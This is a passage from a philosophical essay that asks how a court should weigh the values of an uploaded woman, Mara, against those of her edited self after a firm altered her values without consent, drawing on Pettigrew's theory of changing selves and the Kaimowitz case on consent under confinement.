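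The firm's choice on Monday differs slightly because Pettigrew counts only the selves who would exist in each outcome. If the firm never edits Mara, edited Mara never exists, and freedom scores 10 instead of 5. With equal weights, the firm then needs a score above 110.

Pettigrew has a stricter test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. The combined scores must favour the nudge both before and after it happens. With each Mara counting herself three times as heavily as the other, the edit would fail this test if edited Mara scored bondage at 60 or 120, but pass if she scored it at 320. At 320, bondage would score (¾ × −90) + (¼ × 320) = 12.5 before the edit, which beats 10, and edited Mara would favour it even more strongly.

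One can't dismiss the rule just because it counts satisfaction that someone created. Pettigrew imagines choosing between two meals. In one, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and are then served lemon sorbet. In the other, you take a pill that makes you hate chocolate ice cream and are then served chocolate ice cream. Either pill would leave you preferring chocolate to lemon, but it seems obvious that you should choose the meal you will love. The example is convincing because the diner picks the pill, whereas Mara is like a diner who turned down the meal and was then drugged by the restaurant so that she would enjoy it.

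### Weights that depend on where values came from

The weights have to depend on how each value arose, or the firm could get the verdict it wants by editing Mara's values. If a firm may not benefit from values it wrote into someone without permission, edited Mara's score for the contract should get no weight when the firm relies on it. The original's scores, 10 against −90, then decide the matter, and the technician gains nothing by raising edited Mara's score.

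Pettigrew's suggestions about weights would not produce this result. He thinks people may reasonably give more weight to selves with whom they share memories and values. A narrow edit leaves nearly all of these in place, so edited Mara would keep a large share of the weight. He also compares the deciding self to the chief executive of a company made up of all the person's selves. Edited Mara holds that position after the edit, and she may favour herself as people favour their families. If she gives herself three times the original's weight, bondage wins by 22.5 to 2.5, but if the original does the same for herself, freedom wins by 7.5 to −52.5.

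Another of his suggestions gives the original more protection. He argues that a person may owe some weight to the wishes of past selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from, much as a student might respect the wishes of a grandmother who gave up a lot for her education. If Mara spent years at evening classes to qualify as a bookkeeper, edited Mara owes the original something for that skill. This might justify giving the original's values a fairly heavy weight, but unless they get all the weight, the technician can still make the edited desire strong enough to outweigh them.

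Still, Pettigrew's theory leaves room for a rule about the origins of desires. He raises but does not pursue the question of whether a desire caused by a knock on the head or a drug was formed impermissibly. In his 2022 paper, he allows people to give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. He also objects to letting a government, or anyone else with great power over a person's life, shape ends that she has not settled for herself. In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) points out that Pettigrew's only rational requirement for the weights is that they add up to one, so others can supply further considerations. She thinks this shows how little practical guidance the theory gives.

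Her criticism applies here too. Once the court has ruled that edited Mara's score doesn't count, it no longer needs the sum. It has used a historical account to settle the case, and a follower of Frankfurt, who thinks the origin of a want is irrelevant, has no reason to accept the ruling. The sum is more useful when both sets of values have a respectable history, as when someone who has grown fond of a city over twenty years considers going home.

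The rule about origins also doesn't fit Pettigrew's formula very well, because his weights apply to whole selves and the firm changed only part of one. If edited Mara got no weight, her views about music and friendship would disappear from the sum along with her view of the contract. To avoid that, the court would have to weigh her values one at a time, which would be difficult where the technician strengthened a preference she already had, such as a mild liking for ledgers.

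Wrongful edits can also produce good values. Suppose a technician edits a cruel upload without permission and makes him kind. If only the origin of a value counts, his old cruelty should still decide how he treats people. Burri raises a related difficulty with Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but knows she will later prefer to give the money to charity. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. A court could likewise give more weight to the upload's new kindness and still hold that the technician wronged him.

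But if better values deserve more weight, someone has to say which values are better. *The Desire Machine* proposes that the more fitting a desire is, meaning the more desirable its object, the more a person benefits from satisfying it. This test would apply to each desire separately, and a technician could not make bondage more desirable by making Mara want it more. The test also comes close to a substantive account, since it measures her wants by a standard outside them. The paper allows what is desirable to differ between creatures, as dog food is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. The firm would no doubt say that edited Mara is now the kind of creature for whom service is desirable, and the court would need an argument that she isn't.

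### Putting both selves on one scale

The example assumes that a score of 60 from edited Mara means as much as a score of 60 from the original, and it is hard to say what would make that true. Economists measure the strength of one person's wants by the gambles she would accept. They assign arbitrary numbers to her best and worst outcomes, then place every other outcome by finding the gamble between those two that she considers equally good. The resulting scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, could have a different zero and unit without changing the facts. Edited Mara's 60 and 120 might therefore be the same attitude in different units.

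One way to line up the scales is to score everybody's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this because a man who keeps imagining worse horrors would then seem to value his lemon ice cream more and more. An editor could also exploit the method by weakening Mara's other wants until the contract was all she cared about. Having it would then score 1 and losing it 0.

The court's problem on Saturday is easier than the general one because the original and edited Mara both score both options. Adding 40 to each of edited Mara's scores gives averages of 25 for freedom and 5 for bondage, so freedom still leads by 20 points. The court therefore has to match only the units of the two scales, not their zeros. To do that, it could use a preference the technician didn't edit. If Mara preferred tea to coffee on Monday and prefers it by the same amount on Friday, the court can count that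 gap as one unit on both scales.

Matching only the units is not enough for the firm's choice on Monday, because the two outcomes contain different selves. For such cases, Pettigrew proposes that a person compare intervals. Edited Mara might judge that she values the contract more than she did before the edit, by as much as she used to value a good job over a dull one. Two judgements of this kind would fix both the zero and the unit.

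These methods depend on comparisons that the firm may have corrupted. If the technician secretly halved Mara's taste for tea, everything else she wants would look twice as strong when measured in units of tea. Her memory of how strongly she felt on Monday could also be wrong. The court could check it with Monday's Mara, who can describe those feelings directly, but neither woman has felt both sets of wants at full strength to compare them. If no comparison is possible, the court has two opposite rankings and no way to combine them.

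### What Monday's scan cannot settle

Monday's scan can show what the edit changed, but not what other people had done to Mara before it. Her values on Monday also had causes, some of them perhaps unjust, which is a reason not to treat Monday's Mara as the real one. If someone had scanned the young woman who undereats and run the scan years later, the upload would defend giving her food to the men. Monday's Mara refused to work for nothing, but she may have learned at home that women should be grateful for small wages. If she told a court that a tenth of the usual salary would be fair, the court should not set edited Mara's compensation that low.

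The scan also stays the same while people change for good reasons. Suppose that after ten years edited Mara has become religious, lost interest in her old friends and taken up chess. Unlike the edit, these changes didn't override her refusal. Monday's Mara may find them baffling, but her disapproval is no reason to undo them, just as a ten-year-old's disappointment would be no reason for her adult self to become an astronaut.

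It may be hard to separate the effects of the edit from ten years of ordinary change. An unedited Mara would also have changed, and by now she might accept things that Monday's Mara would hate. The fairest comparison would be with an unedited Mara ten years on, but someone would have to let a copy live through those years, perhaps on a fast computer, and she would have lived them to provide evidence.

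### Bringing the original back

Running the scan even for an hour raises the same problem. If uploads are conscious, whoever runs it creates a person who remembers Mara's childhood and expects her life to continue. Pausing her might be acceptable if the court had a definite plan to restart her, but deleting her would be like killing a witness after her testimony. She would need computing time, legal protection and some way to earn a living. Before running the scan, a court should therefore ask whether the recorded interview already answers its question, as it does on whether Mara agreed to bondage.

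Examining the scan without running it would be less troubling, and experts may one day be able to read some values directly from a file. But predicting everything she would say might require so much detail that the computer would in effect be running her.

If she wakes, she has good claims against the firm, which scanned her to get free labour. Her claim to edited Mara's life is weaker, because edited Mara has been living it, and their equal claims to the same name and past do not entitle either to replace the other.

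A court that wanted to restore the original could do it in three ways. It could run Monday's scan alongside edited Mara, which would leave her as she is. It could overwrite her file with the scan, which would erase everything she has lived through since Monday. Or it could reverse the edit and keep her memories intact.

Overwriting her file after ten years looks like killing her, even if the woman who wakes afterwards is delighted. Reversing the edit is harder to judge. If the edit was small enough for Mara to survive it, edited Mara would probably survive a prompt reversal, but the court would still be changing her mind against her will, as the firm did. If the edit was so sweeping that it replaced Mara with somebody else, reversing it would end the life of a woman who had done nothing wrong. After ten years, even a small edit might have spread into so many friendships and habits that a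 technician could not remove it without removing much of her.

So a court should offer reversal but not order it. Edited Mara's refusal also comes from the technician, which is a reason to doubt it but not to override it, just as a prison doctor may not operate on a prisoner who says no. A court might have reason to act if the edit had left her in agony that she couldn't describe, or made her dangerous to others, because those reasons don't depend on preferring Monday's values.

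### Evidence in the firm's hands

All of this assumes that Monday's file is an unaltered copy of Mara as she was on Monday. A firm that can edit an upload can also edit a saved scan, and a technician could make her slightly more willing before handing the file over. If the firm took several scans, it could keep the one from the day she was most tired. Storing the file in an independent archive would help. The firm could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file later. But the fingerprint would not reveal changes the firm made before depositing it, or scans the firm threw away.

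Even if the saved file is unaltered, the mind run from it may tell the firm what the firm wants to hear, because it is in the firm's power. A Michigan court considered this kind of danger in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* (1973). The state had confined a man, whom the court called John Doe, since 1955 under a law on "criminal sexual psychopaths". Researchers wanted to compare a drug with brain surgery as treatments for uncontrollable aggression, and Doe signed a form consenting to the operation. His parents agreed and two committees approved it. Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal aid lawyer, sued to stop it.

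The judges held that a mental patient held by the state against his will cannot validly consent to experimental brain surgery. Long confinement can weaken a patient's ability to decide. Nobody knew enough about the operation's risks and benefits to inform Doe properly, and he could hardly choose freely when his release might depend on cooperating with the people who were asking. During the case the court also ruled that the state was detaining him unconstitutionally, and he then withdrew his consent.

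The ruling takes a choice away from any detained patient who really does want the operation. The judges limited the ruling to experimental surgery and allowed that patients might be able to consent to such a procedure once doctors had accepted it. If their point about confinement were applied more widely, detained patients could consent to almost nothing.

If Monday's Mara agrees to be edited while the firm is running her scan on its own computer, she may be agreeing because the firm can switch her off. Doe's case suggests that before a court asks what she wants, it should move her to independent hardware, give her a lawyer and guarantee that she will keep running whatever she says. Like Doe, she may have a wish that she will express only once it is safe. Edited Mara should have the same protection, though she has no suppressed wish to reveal.

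The firm's power over Mara also gives her original refusal more weight. Doe agreed when his situation pushed him towards saying yes, but Mara refused on Monday even though she depended on the firm for her existence and had every reason to please it.
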